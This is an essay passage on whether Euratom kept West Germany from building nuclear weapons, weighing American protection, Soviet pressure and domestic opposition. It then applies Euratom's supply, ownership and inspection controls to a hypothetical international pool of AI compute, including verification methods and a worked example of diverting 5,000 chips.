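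The government could instead declare its purpose openly. That would have satisfied Euratom in 1957, but it would not while Germany remains in the NPT. Euratom is a party to the IAEA agreement, so the Commission would have to treat the declaration as notice of a breach.

Once Germany had left the NPT, the government could claim the Euratom treaty's defence exemption. The current regulation provides for military plants only in France, but a regulation cannot override the treaty, and the Court's 2005 ruling that the treaty does not cover military activities would support Germany's claim. The three months' notice required to leave the NPT would probably do more to stop a weapons project than any Euratom procedure, because other governments could use the time to threaten sanctions or offer protection.

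Euratom would still have one strong objection, because its supply agreements restrict uranium from countries such as Canada, Australia and the United States to peaceful use. The Commission would have to enforce those limits whatever Germany's status under the NPT. Unlike France in 1960, which had its own ore, Germany no longer has a mine, and it would need uranium free of such conditions.

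## Did Euratom close off a German bomb?

Euratom's inspectors have worked in Germany since 1960, and Germany has never built a bomb. People who credit the treaty with that result can mean two things. The strong claim is that West Germany would probably have built a bomb without Euratom. The British MP William Warbey came close to making this claim in the House of Commons in April 1956. The weak claim is that Euratom made a secret or quick attempt harder and more politically damaging, whether or not any West German government would have tried.

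Showing that Euratom closed off a German bomb requires evidence that a West German government wanted a bomb enough to build one, and that Euratom prevented it. The best evidence would be a cabinet paper showing that the government dropped a weapons project because it feared the inspectors. It would also help if comparable countries outside the treaty had gone ahead with a bomb. The claim fails if other obstacles would have stopped West Germany anyway.

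The weak claim requires much less. It holds if inspectors covered the plants that a weapons programme would have used, Bonn could not easily have worked around the inspectors, other governments would have acted on what they found, and nobody else would have noticed the programme just as soon.

The best-known cabinet record does not support the strong claim that Euratom closed off a German bomb. It shows Adenauer recommending Euratom to his ministers in October 1956 as the quickest route to the possibility of producing nuclear weapons.

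### What historians credit to Euratom

Skogmar comes closest to the strong claim. He concludes that Euratom turned out to be more an arrangement for keeping West Germany non-nuclear than a project of European integration, and that by helping to create it, the United States achieved its aim of controlling German military ambitions. He writes that some of the rules on supply and ownership were not applied in practice, but the safeguards worked. He regards Euratom as a temporary instrument that served this purpose until West Germany joined the NPT.

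Skogmar has good evidence for what the Americans wanted but much less for what the treaty achieved, because he studies the negotiations of 1955 to 1957 and gives the following decade only a few sentences. He writes that checking Adenauer's promise to the WEU became Euratom's reason for existing, but Euratom's inspectors had no authority over that promise, and their checks would have exposed only some ways of breaking it.

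Skogmar also argues that France and West Germany might have developed weapons together inside Euratom if France had accepted equality with West Germany, and that the French choice of a national bomb made this less likely. On this view, the defence exemption, usually considered the treaty's great flaw, had one useful effect. The record only partly supports this. France opened weapons talks with West Germany and Italy in 1957 despite the exemption, but de Gaulle ended them once he was committed to a purely French force.

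The subtitle of the historian Michael Eckert's 1990 essay on nuclear energy and Western integration translates as "the taming of West German nuclear nationalism". That fairly describes Strauss's defeat in 1956 over an independent industrial policy, but he did not give up the thought of a bomb when he moved to the defence ministry.

Mallard, whose account of the NPT dispute stresses the wording of treaties, asked in 2008 whether Euratom could be a model for the Middle East. He thought a regional authority with real powers over national programmes would do more against proliferation than looser cooperation. He valued Euratom's safeguards, its assurance of fuel, and the confidence members gain when a neighbour must start new nuclear work under common rules. He also warned other drafters to avoid the treaty's weaknesses. His reasons for treating Euratom as a model support the weak claim, and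 they could hold even if West Germany would have restrained itself without it.

In *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a study of American policy towards West Germany and Israel, Lahti (2009) gives the main credit to American protection rather than Euratom. She calls West Germany an anomaly, a major power that depends on others for its security, and argues that it accepted this position because NATO's institutions made American protection credible. In her account, West Germany kept the option of producing nuclear weapons but was satisfied enough not to use it.

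### How much did Bonn want a bomb?

Euratom could only have stopped a German bomb if someone was trying to build one. Schwarz thinks Adenauer would probably have liked to make West Germany a nuclear power like Britain or France, had he been able to, but knew this was out of reach. Adenauer never ordered a national programme, and even Kollert does not claim that anyone else did.

Foreign governments looked for signs of a West German nuclear weapons programme. According to a July 1962 report in the Wilson Center's collection of declassified records, the American embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to start one, alone or with France, although some German leaders kept the possibility in the back of their minds. In May 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of nuclear cooperation between West Germany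 and France. An intelligence estimate that June found no plans for an independent German weapon, but added that large power reactors and a plutonium separation plant would bring the country to the threshold of one.

The British searched again in 1969. That March, senior French officials warned of secret West German projects to separate plutonium, and an adviser to de Gaulle said the Germans really wanted a national nuclear force. Bollfrass recounts in *Strategic Gossip* that the Joint Intelligence Committee in London ordered a review of every available indicator. The draft report, which took months, found "no evidence" of a military programme. It concluded that West Germany was "extremely unlikely" to want one and would have technical difficulty with it anyway. A British diplomat in Bonn suspected the French of spreading the story to spoil British-German cooperation on centrifuges.

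The affair suggests that Euratom's inspections had not settled doubts about West Germany's nuclear work. France had belonged to Euratom for eleven years, but French officials still believed, or found it useful to say, that West Germany was hiding plutonium work. The British, who were not members, relied on their own analysts.

Bollfrass thinks political scientists have exaggerated West German ambitions. In work with Darren Lim, he finds that many studies report only the evidence that fits their argument, treat joint projects with allies as attempts at an independent bomb, and combine the intentions of the 1950s with the reactors of the 1960s. The last error matters most for judging Euratom's effect. When Adenauer was most interested in a bomb, in 1956 and 1957, West Germany had no plutonium to inspect. By the time it had plenty, the chancellor was Willy Brandt, who had signed the NPT.

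The complaint about joint projects is less convincing. Given the limits of the 1954 promise, a project with France was the obvious way for West Germany to get a bomb. The French, German and Italian defence ministers signed a secret protocol on 25 November 1957, eight months after their governments had signed the Euratom treaty. This was the closest documented thing to a real attempt at a German bomb, and the coming inspections did not deter the ministers. De Gaulle ended the project, which Euratom's rules would not have prevented.

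This largely refutes the strong claim. Without Euratom, a West German government might have tried again by itself, but several other things discouraged that.

### The American guarantee and the threat to leave

From 1955 NATO protected West Germany, with large American forces on its territory backed by nuclear weapons. The simplest explanation of West Germany's restraint is that a protected country doesn't need a bomb. The timing of Adenauer's interest in a bomb supports this, because it rose when the protection looked doubtful. After reports in July 1956 of American troop cuts, he wrote in a letter that American troops would be gone from Germany within three years, or four at most.

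He had some grounds to doubt the American guarantee, because the United States wanted to bring its troops home. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of American strategy in the early Cold War, describes how successive administrations tried and failed to get those troops out of Western Europe by building up France and West Germany. Eisenhower did keep the divisions in place in 1956, though, partly because of how withdrawal would have affected Adenauer.

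Gerzhoy (2015) bases his theory in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* on that doubt. An ally in danger can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it has reason to want both the protection and a bomb. Reassurance alone will not stop it from building one, so the protector must also threaten to leave if it does and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on its protector's forces, as West Germany did.

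Miller (2016) notes in *Article Review 50*, a largely favourable review, that Gerzhoy counts 12 American allies and clients out of 27 that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War in spite of American protection. Some of them had American troops and nuclear weapons on their territory. These cases are a problem for theories in which a strong guarantee removes an ally's wish for a bomb. Miller raises them against one such theory, by the political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs, who nonetheless agree with Gerzhoy about American pressure on Bonn.

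The best-known evidence for the threat is the British defence minister Peter Thorneycroft's September 1962 record of a talk with Kennedy, which is in the Wilson Center collection. Kennedy said that if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and might even have to "haul out". In November 1961, he had asked Adenauer whether he stood by the 1954 promise, and Adenauer said that he did, as long as circumstances did not change. In February 1963, the new West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, assured Kennedy that his country would not go on nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French. At the time, American officials were using the prospect of withdrawal to try to break up the new alignment between France and West Germany.

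So the West German government must have known roughly what it would lose by building a bomb. Still, Kennedy made his starkest remark to a British minister, so although it shows what he was thinking, we can't tell from it what he told Bonn. The threat also came late, four years after the project with France and Italy had ended, and in July the embassy had found no intention to begin another.

American behaviour in 1957 fits Gerzhoy's theory worst. Schwarz writes that the United States knew about the nuclear cooperation between France and West Germany, though it is unclear how much it knew about the weapons side. According to the Wilson Center, Eisenhower did not object to West German nuclear weapons, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time". West Germany's one serious attempt to get them therefore went ahead without a threat from Eisenhower, and a French president ended it for French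 reasons. American pressure may still have kept West Germany from trying again.

Miller objects that Gerzhoy is vague about how many troops, or how much consultation, it takes to reassure an ally. He also objects that if American threats were so effective, Bonn should have expected them and never shown an interest in nuclear weapons. His answer to the second objection is that the United States had no reputation for punishing proliferators until the 1970s, so the West Germans may not have seen the pressure coming. This is plausible, and it implies that fear of American sanctions can explain little of Bonn's caution in the 1950s.

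Others doubt how hard Washington could push. Lahti finds that it felt obliged to treat the West Germans well, for fear of turning them towards revenge or neutrality. An American withdrawal would also have hurt the United States by opening Western Europe to Soviet pressure, and West Germany's economic strength made lesser penalties less frightening. Jonas Schneider and Gerzhoy debated the question in *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (2016), which appeared in the same journal as Gerzhoy's earlier article. Bollfrass cites a book by Schneider as proof that many of the relevant German records are open to researchers, so this dispute should be easier to settle than most.

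The American security guarantee and the threat to withdraw it are hard to separate, because the threat only works on a country that values the protection. Together they probably did more than anything else to keep West Germany from pursuing a national weapons programme. A bomb would have taken years to build, and the country would have been most vulnerable during that time, with the United States looking for a reason to leave.

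### A share in NATO's weapons

The United States also offered West Germany a part in NATO's nuclear forces. From the late 1950s the West German army acquired aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, but American troops kept the warheads. In September 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described a larger plan to Adenauer. Five allied countries, including West Germany, would have access to medium-range Polaris missiles, which the United States would own and guard at first. Adenauer thought the plan excellent and wrote to Eisenhower several times to urge it on, but it was never carried out.

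The next plan was the multilateral force, or MLF, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that it was meant partly to make the Germans less likely to press for nuclear weapons of their own. He wrote to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that if it failed the Germans were "bound to move in much more dangerous directions", perhaps a partly secret arrangement with the French and eventually an independent effort. The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko argued instead that contact with the weapons would infect West Germany with "the nuclear disease".

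A country that wanted a bomb because it distrusted the Americans would hardly have been satisfied with these substitutes, since only the Americans could release the warheads. Adenauer said later that he had shown interest in the MLF mainly so that nobody could accuse Bonn of turning down a generous offer, and that he doubted the offer was sincere or practical. Schwarz also reports that until 1962 the West German government had no precise information about the American nuclear weapons on its own soil, and it had no say over their use.

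If the MLF had been holding back a West German bomb, its collapse in the mid-1960s should have led Bonn to start a weapons programme, as Kennedy had predicted. Miller, following Gerzhoy, writes that Bonn did become interested in nuclear weapons again when President Johnson abandoned the plan, but the British could find no resulting programme in 1969. This is an imperfect test, because West Germany kept its aircraft and missiles and gained a permanent seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group. These lesser forms of participation may have been enough to stop it from seeking a bomb. More likely, they eased the complaint about status, which politicians felt strongly, but did less about the fear of abandonment.

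They also showed how far the country was from running a nuclear force by itself. NATO had asked the West German army for 40 units of surface-to-surface missiles by the end of 1963. In May 1958 Bonn had to reply that it could manage only 28 of these, and only 6 of 28 anti-aircraft missile units.

### Moscow, the voters and reunification

The Soviet Union had strong reasons to oppose a German bomb and could apply pressure, above all in Berlin. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* describes how Soviet leaders used Adenauer's remarks about nuclear weapons to justify their pressure on the city between 1958 and 1961. According to Bollfrass, the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A Constructed Peace* that fear of a nuclear-armed Germany drove much of the Soviet hostility of those years. Lahti finds Trachtenberg otherwise very perceptive but thinks he overstates the importance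 of Germany's nuclear status.

Soviet pressure gave West Germany reasons both for and against building a bomb. A hostile army on the border is the usual reason for wanting one. But the Berlin crisis left Adenauer needing the support of all three Western powers, and Schwarz writes that it badly restricted his freedom of movement. Adenauer also had to consider that Moscow might treat a West German bomb as a cause for war. On balance, Soviet pressure made a national programme less attractive than accepting whatever the Americans would share.

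Domestic opposition was large and well informed. On 4 April 1957, Adenauer told a press conference that tactical nuclear weapons were just a further development of artillery. Eight days later, eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists answered him in the Göttingen Manifesto. They pointed out that each such weapon had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb. They wrote that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by expressly and voluntarily renouncing nuclear weapons of every kind, and that none of them would take part in making, testing or using one.

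A government that wanted a bomb would have gone first to the signatories. They included Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had discovered nuclear fission, as well as Heisenberg, Maier-Leibnitz and Karl Wirtz, a leading reactor designer at Karlsruhe. Eighteen scientists could not have stopped a determined state, which would have turned to younger men at Siemens or Degussa. They also promised in the same document to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy, so they went on building skills that a later government could have used. Still, a secret project would have been hard to staff after the profession's best-known members had publicly refused to take part.

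On 11 May Adenauer told his party's board that 67 per cent of West Germans in a poll opposed nuclear weapons for the army. He said that fear of the bomb was emotional and would be very hard to master after what Germans had gone through in the last war. For a time he feared the issue would ruin his election campaign, but his party and its Bavarian ally won an absolute majority in September. Early in 1958 parliament approved the equipment that could deliver American warheads, despite a mass protest movement called Kampf dem Atomtod ("Fight Atomic Death").

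The poll and the election show that a government could go against public opinion on this subject and survive. But the 67 per cent were objecting to nuclear weapons for the army within NATO. Schwarz thinks an attempt at a national bomb would have been political suicide, because the outcry in the West as well as the East would have strengthened the opposition at home. No poll tests this directly, but it seems right, because much of Adenauer's popularity rested on having brought West Germany back among respectable nations.

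The Nazi past shaped foreigners' attitudes to West Germany's nuclear status as much as Germans' own. In 1960 the British Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell asked a question about West Germany that few politicians would have asked about Italy: "What is wrong with discrimination against her?" (quoted in Schrafstetter 2024, *The Long Shadow of the Past*).

The wish for reunification gave Bonn another reason to be cautious about building a bomb, since no Soviet government would have let East Germany join a nuclear-armed West Germany. It also gave Bonn a reason not to renounce nuclear weapons permanently. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department paper for the American delegation to Adenauer's funeral, traced all of Germany's difficulties over the NPT to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons forever without some progress in overcoming Soviet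 opposition to reunification. The option was most useful as a bargaining chip while it went unused, which helps explain why West Germany kept it open for fifteen years without building a weapon.

### Comparison with other countries

Several countries that resembled West Germany in one respect or another faced the same choice, inside Euratom and outside it.

| Country | In Euratom from 1958 | American ally by treaty | Weapons work | Result |
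|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | National programme | Bomb in 1960 |
| West Germany | Yes | Yes | Talks with France and Italy, 1957–58 | No bomb |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | The same talks | No bomb |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No known programme | No bomb |
| Sweden | No | No | Research from 1945 | Gave it up in the 1960s |
| Switzerland | No | No | Studies from 1945 | Gave it up after signing the NPT |
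| Israel | No | No | National programme | Bomb by the late 1960s |

Euratom membership alone did not prevent a bomb, since France was a member and built one. France had the same treaty, inspectors and American ally as West Germany. But it had its own uranium and no Soviet army on its border, it had not renounced making nuclear weapons as West Germany had in 1954, and it was not a divided country that needed others' permission to reunite. In Badalassi and Gloriant's account, the two countries moved apart from 1959. The French bomb fed a partly illusory belief that France had recovered its independence, while West Germany drew closer to the Americans and British in NATO, and nuclear questions eventually became taboo between Paris and Bonn. That taboo probably did more than any article of the Euratom treaty to prevent West Germany from getting a bomb with French help.

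Sweden shows that an advanced country could give up a bomb without Euratom. It had its own uranium and in the 1950s planned heavy-water reactors that could have supplied plutonium for weapons as well as heat and electricity. The governing Social Democrats, who were divided, postponed the decision, spent the money on conventional forces and signed the NPT in 1968. Cheap American fuel, sold only for peaceful use, made the Swedish reactors look like a poor investment, much as it did in West Germany.

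In 1958 the Swiss government declared that the army should have nuclear weapons if its defence required them. Voters left the government free to go ahead, rejecting a ban on the weapons in 1962 and a proposal to require a referendum before acquiring them in 1963. Switzerland had no American guarantee and was not in Euratom, yet it built no nuclear weapons and signed the NPT in 1969. Cost, the lack of suitable material and a falling sense of danger seem to have been enough to stop it.

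Both countries were neutral and neither had lost a world war, so they are imperfect stand-ins for a West Germany outside Euratom. Norway is a closer match in one way, because it belonged to NATO but not to Euratom. It produced heavy water and had a reactor running by 1951, but it built no bomb. Lahti's comparison with Israel also suggests that American protection mattered, since Israel had no formal American guarantee and did build a bomb.

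Italy and the Netherlands fit the view that Euratom restrained its members, but other explanations fit equally well. Both countries had American protection and American nuclear weapons on their soil. By Adenauer's account, the Dutch had also volunteered in 1954 to join his renunciation, so they had little desire to escape it.

If Euratom had reduced interest in the bomb, its members should have shown less interest than other American allies. Half of the six founders (France, West Germany and Italy) pursued or explored nuclear weapons, compared with 44 per cent of Gerzhoy's 27 American allies and clients. The difference is not meaningful, because one more or one fewer founder doing so would change the founders' share by 17 points.

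We could learn little from such numbers even if the treaty had worked well. Suppose that each of the six had a 20 per cent chance of building a bomb without Euratom and a 10 per cent chance with it, and that they decided independently. The chance that exactly one of them builds a bomb, as happened, is then 39 per cent without the treaty and 35 per cent with it, so this outcome is slightly more likely if the treaty did nothing than if it halved the risk. If we leave out France, because the treaty exempted its weapons, the evidence favours a useful treaty, but by less than two to one. The chance that none of the other five builds a bomb is 33 per cent without the treaty and 59 per cent with it.

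The comparisons therefore show that Euratom was neither sufficient nor necessary for nuclear restraint. They cannot show whether it had a moderate effect on one country, so evidence of such an effect on West Germany has to come from how the treaty worked there.

### Detection, delay, cost and intention

The strong claim is very probably false. American protection and the fear of losing it, the danger from Moscow, opposition at home and the hope of reunification would have stopped a national programme even without Euratom. Several of these obstacles would each have been enough, so removing Euratom, which was not the largest obstacle, would have changed nothing. The weak claim still holds, though it is better supported for some kinds of attempt than for others.

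The strongest argument that Euratom closed off a German bomb is that it made diversion easier to detect. A West German government that took plutonium from a declared plant would have had to falsify accounts that foreign inspectors checked, and no other body had the right to check all of them. But West Germany could not separate plutonium on an industrial scale until 1971, so for a long time there was little to take. IAEA inspectors arrived in 1977, so Euratom's inspectors were the only international check on large amounts of separated plutonium for about six years, all of them after West Germany had signed the NPT.

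Before 1971, the most likely secret route to a German bomb relied on a small hidden plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. American and British intelligence were looking for such a plant, but Euratom was not. Euratom still helped, because its accounts might have revealed that the fuel was missing.

Euratom would have delayed a secret programme more than an open one. A secret programme would have needed duplicates of the declared plants, so that those plants could keep to their declared uses. The Karlsruhe separation plant took four years to build, and a cruder one would have taken less time, so a delay of one to four years is a reasonable guess. Euratom would hardly have delayed an open programme, because the treaty allowed a member to declare a military purpose, but such a programme would immediately have broken the promise of 1954 and faced American opposition.

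Building a bomb would have damaged West Germany politically mostly because of those other commitments. Euratom added to the potential damage by making accusations easier to prove. In 1969 the French had a rumour that the British could not confirm. A measured gap of several kilograms in a plutonium account would have been much harder to dismiss, provided that the Commission was willing to publish it. A breach would also have threatened the supply of American fuel and set West Germany against its partners in the Common Market, on which its exporters increasingly relied.

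The Common Market may even have been Euratom's most important effect. Skogmar thinks agreement on Euratom was probably a precondition for agreement on the Common Market. If he is right, without Euratom West Germany might also have been outside any common market, less tied to its neighbours and with less to lose. This is the best argument left for something like the strong claim, but it depends on an alternative history of Western Europe, and in most versions of that history the American guarantee would still have existed.

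Euratom made it harder for West Germany to build a bomb but easier to keep the option of building one. Its inspections shielded the country's growing nuclear industry, which made that option more realistic each year.

The evidence that Euratom changed West Germany's intentions is the weakest. Adenauer wanted to keep the nuclear option open both before and after the treaty, until his death in 1967. Schwarz sees the change in Adenauer's successors, who began to accept non-nuclear status under the coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed in late 1966 and later took pride in it. Nobody has traced that change to Euratom. Years of routine inspection may have made non-nuclear status easier for officials and industry to accept, but the same politicians were also seeking better relations with the East, which gave them a much more direct reason to give up the nuclear option.

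## What the case suggests for pooling AI compute

Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, but hardly ever on Euratom. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, covers proposals based on the IAEA, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and the international bodies for civil aviation and climate science. Other proposals draw on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to run a global satellite network. Nobody seems to have published a plan for an AI pool modelled on Euratom.

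Euratom's founders wanted to develop nuclear technology together and to check what each member did with it. The usual models separate these two jobs. CERN's members share machines and results and have little reason to inspect one another, while the IAEA inspects but does not run a common industry. Allies who pooled AI compute would probably have to do both jobs, as Euratom did.

### Pools that build and pools that restrain

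Many of the recent plans respond to dependence on the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. In June 2026 Washington ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced access to Mythos for institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The government later lifted the restrictions, but its allies had seen how quickly it could impose them. That autumn, Brookings'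 *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued for cooperation among middle powers.

Some pooling plans aim to build capability. Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some compute but too little scale to keep up alone, to train leading models together. Members would pool chips, staff and data around a few core sites and could share the resulting models under licence. The group bases its argument on cost, projecting that the price of a single leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Developers pay for training once, however many people use the model, so several countries can sensibly split the bill. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a similar project with €30–35 billion over three years. France, Germany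 and the European Commission planned a joint non-profit initiative for early 2026, according to the Centre's *Frontier AI initiative*. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that a coalition of democracies, including the United States, pool sites, electricity, capital and supply chains.

Other plans aim to stop countries from building alone. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather AI chips into monitored sites and forbid large training runs. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a commercial precedent suits artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work, better than CERN or the Manhattan Project because its uses will probably be mainly commercial. Forethought's *What an international project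 to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the benefit to giving one project a monopoly and stopping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Under that plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspection agency and a chip treaty for restraint, and a separate US-led partnership for development.

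Euratom's promoters sold it mainly as a way to build a nuclear industry, but members never built the common enrichment plant and developed rival reactors at home. Euratom's inspections outlasted these plans for a shared industry. Abecassis and colleagues explain how members of an AI compute pool might share costs, models and decisions, but they say little about how members would check what a partner did with its share of the chips. Euratom's record suggests that a pool's founders should write the inspection rules carefully, even if they consider inspection secondary.

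### Carrying the controls over

| Euratom control | Equivalent in a compute pool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supply monopoly | One agency buys AI chips for all members | Delay is expensive, and members can rent chips elsewhere |
| Community ownership | The pool owns the chips and members use them | The valuable product is the model, which anyone holding it can copy |
| Checks on declared use | Operators declare large computing jobs and inspectors verify them | Permitted and forbidden training look alike |
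| Defence exemption | Military and weapons-laboratory chips leave inspection | The same model can serve civil and military users |

A purchasing monopoly would be easier to run for chips than it was for uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agency that bought from so few suppliers could register each chip before a member received it. That register might be worth more than any discount the agency negotiated, because inspectors would know which chips each member should have.

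But members of a compute pool would tolerate less delay than Euratom's members. The Euratom treaty let users buy elsewhere when the Supply Agency could not deliver within a reasonable time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value. If a compute agency with the same exception were slow, its members would constantly buy elsewhere, and it would have little real monopoly.

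Ownership is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to copy the Euratom treaty. Euratom owned special fissile materials but left reactors and centrifuges to their operators. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium. The second comparison fits Euratom better, and it implies that a pool that owned only chips would own the equipment but not what it produces, which is the reverse of Euratom's arrangement.

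The product is a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A pool could claim legal ownership of the weights too. Abecassis and colleagues leave founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them. For a pool meant to restrain its members, this choice would matter more than who owned the hardware.

Legal ownership of the chips would still be of some use to the pool. The pool could recall them, or cut their power if they were in a building it controlled, whereas the Euratom Commission has never withdrawn material from anyone. Ownership would also let the pool deal directly with foreign suppliers and inspectors, as Euratom did during the NPT negotiations.

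The defence exemption would be the hardest of the four controls to apply sensibly to AI compute. Plutonium that a government assigned to defence left the civil stock, whereas a model can be in civil and military use at the same time. A member could train a model on inspected chips, declare it as civil and give a copy to its armed forces while companies went on using the original. A government could also use the same cluster for exempt work one week and civil work the next.

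A pool could separate military from civilian compute by counting chips. A member that wanted compute for its armed forces or weapons laboratories would tell its partners how many chips it was withdrawing from the pool. Euratom's other members had no such figure for French plutonium.

### What inspectors could check

Researchers have already worked out much of this verification, at least on paper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that operators used their declared compute as they said, and that nobody is using undeclared compute. Compute is easier to account for than data or algorithms because the chips are specialised and fill large buildings.

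The same study describes six independent ways to gather evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using the last three soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

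Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reaches a similar conclusion. Operators already have billing records and power meters, but a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari considers tamper-proof equipment an unrealistic goal and recommends equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's does. Allies who mostly trust one another could probably accept that standard sooner than rivals.

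Ansari reports that software can already distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy in tests across ten model designs, but those tests assumed a cooperative operator. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if forbidden jobs were rare. Suppose a pool runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are forbidden, and the software errs 5 per cent of the time in both directions. It would flag 9 or 10 of the forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. The pool's inspectors would also have a harder task than the one tested, because nearly everything in an AI pool is AI work and they would need to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

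*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors could compare the record with the operator's declarations, though someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed. Another method is to rerun a sample of declared jobs in a small computing centre that both sides guard and see whether the results match. In the 1950s and 1960s, German firms feared that inspectors would steal their secrets. AI companies have the same worry with better reason, because copying a model's weights is enough to steal the model. Much of the research on verification is therefore about ways to check a job without reading its code or data.

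Researchers disagree about undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is the usual unit for comparing compute. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search.

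Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful. A site with only 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Among measured commercial buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent drew power that steadily. Parshall also describes a method that closely resembles Euratom's bookkeeping, in which a utility looks for a gap between the electricity entering a branch of the grid and the total on its customers' meters. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against hidden cannabis farms and cut electricity theft by over 80 per cent.

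The two findings differ mostly because Parshall assumes access to utility records, which rivals would rarely give each other but allies might. The method still works poorly when someone hides chips behind a large factory's meter, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. In many of the American cases, covering the hidden sites would take about 30,000 physical inspections a year, close to the number the US workplace safety agency already does. Euratom has never routinely searched for undeclared plants, so a compute pool with these powers would start with an advantage over Euratom.

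### Five thousand chips

Suppose a member government secretly takes 5,000 chips from a pool of 100,000. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The government runs them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

Policymakers and researchers use the number of operations as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. The table shows how long the 5,000 chips would take to reach some of the thresholds they have set.

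| Line | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' proposed limit on further training of an existing model | 10^23 | 14 hours |
| Scher and colleagues' proposed limit on training a new model | 10^24 | 6 days |
| Threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 58 days |
| Training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 116 days |
| Higher EU threshold that some experts recommend | 10^26 | 19 months |
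| Limit in the two most permissive treaty proposals | 10^27 | 16 years |

The treaty limits come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the EU figures from Ansari, and the GPT-4 figure from Belfield. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the NPT and the IAEA as strong precedents and also proposes a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP. Training on the diverted chips would exceed that limit before the end of the second month. The two most permissive proposals would not ban the 90-day run, but they too would require a licence for any training above 10^25 FLOP.

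The run would be small compared with those of the leading companies. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued from GPT-4 in 2023, a leading run in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, some 80 times what the diverted chips could do. But developers also learn to get more from each operation, about three times more each year at the current rate Parshall uses. After three years, the diverted chips' 1.6 × 10^25 operations would achieve what would have taken more than 4 × 10^26 in 2023, about twenty times the compute used to train GPT-4. So the government would not catch up with the leaders, but it could well build something better than anything that existed in 2023. Whether that is alarming depends on whether the danger lies in falling behind the leaders or in what a model can do by itself, as with a crude atomic bomb,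 which is dangerous even to a country with hydrogen bombs.

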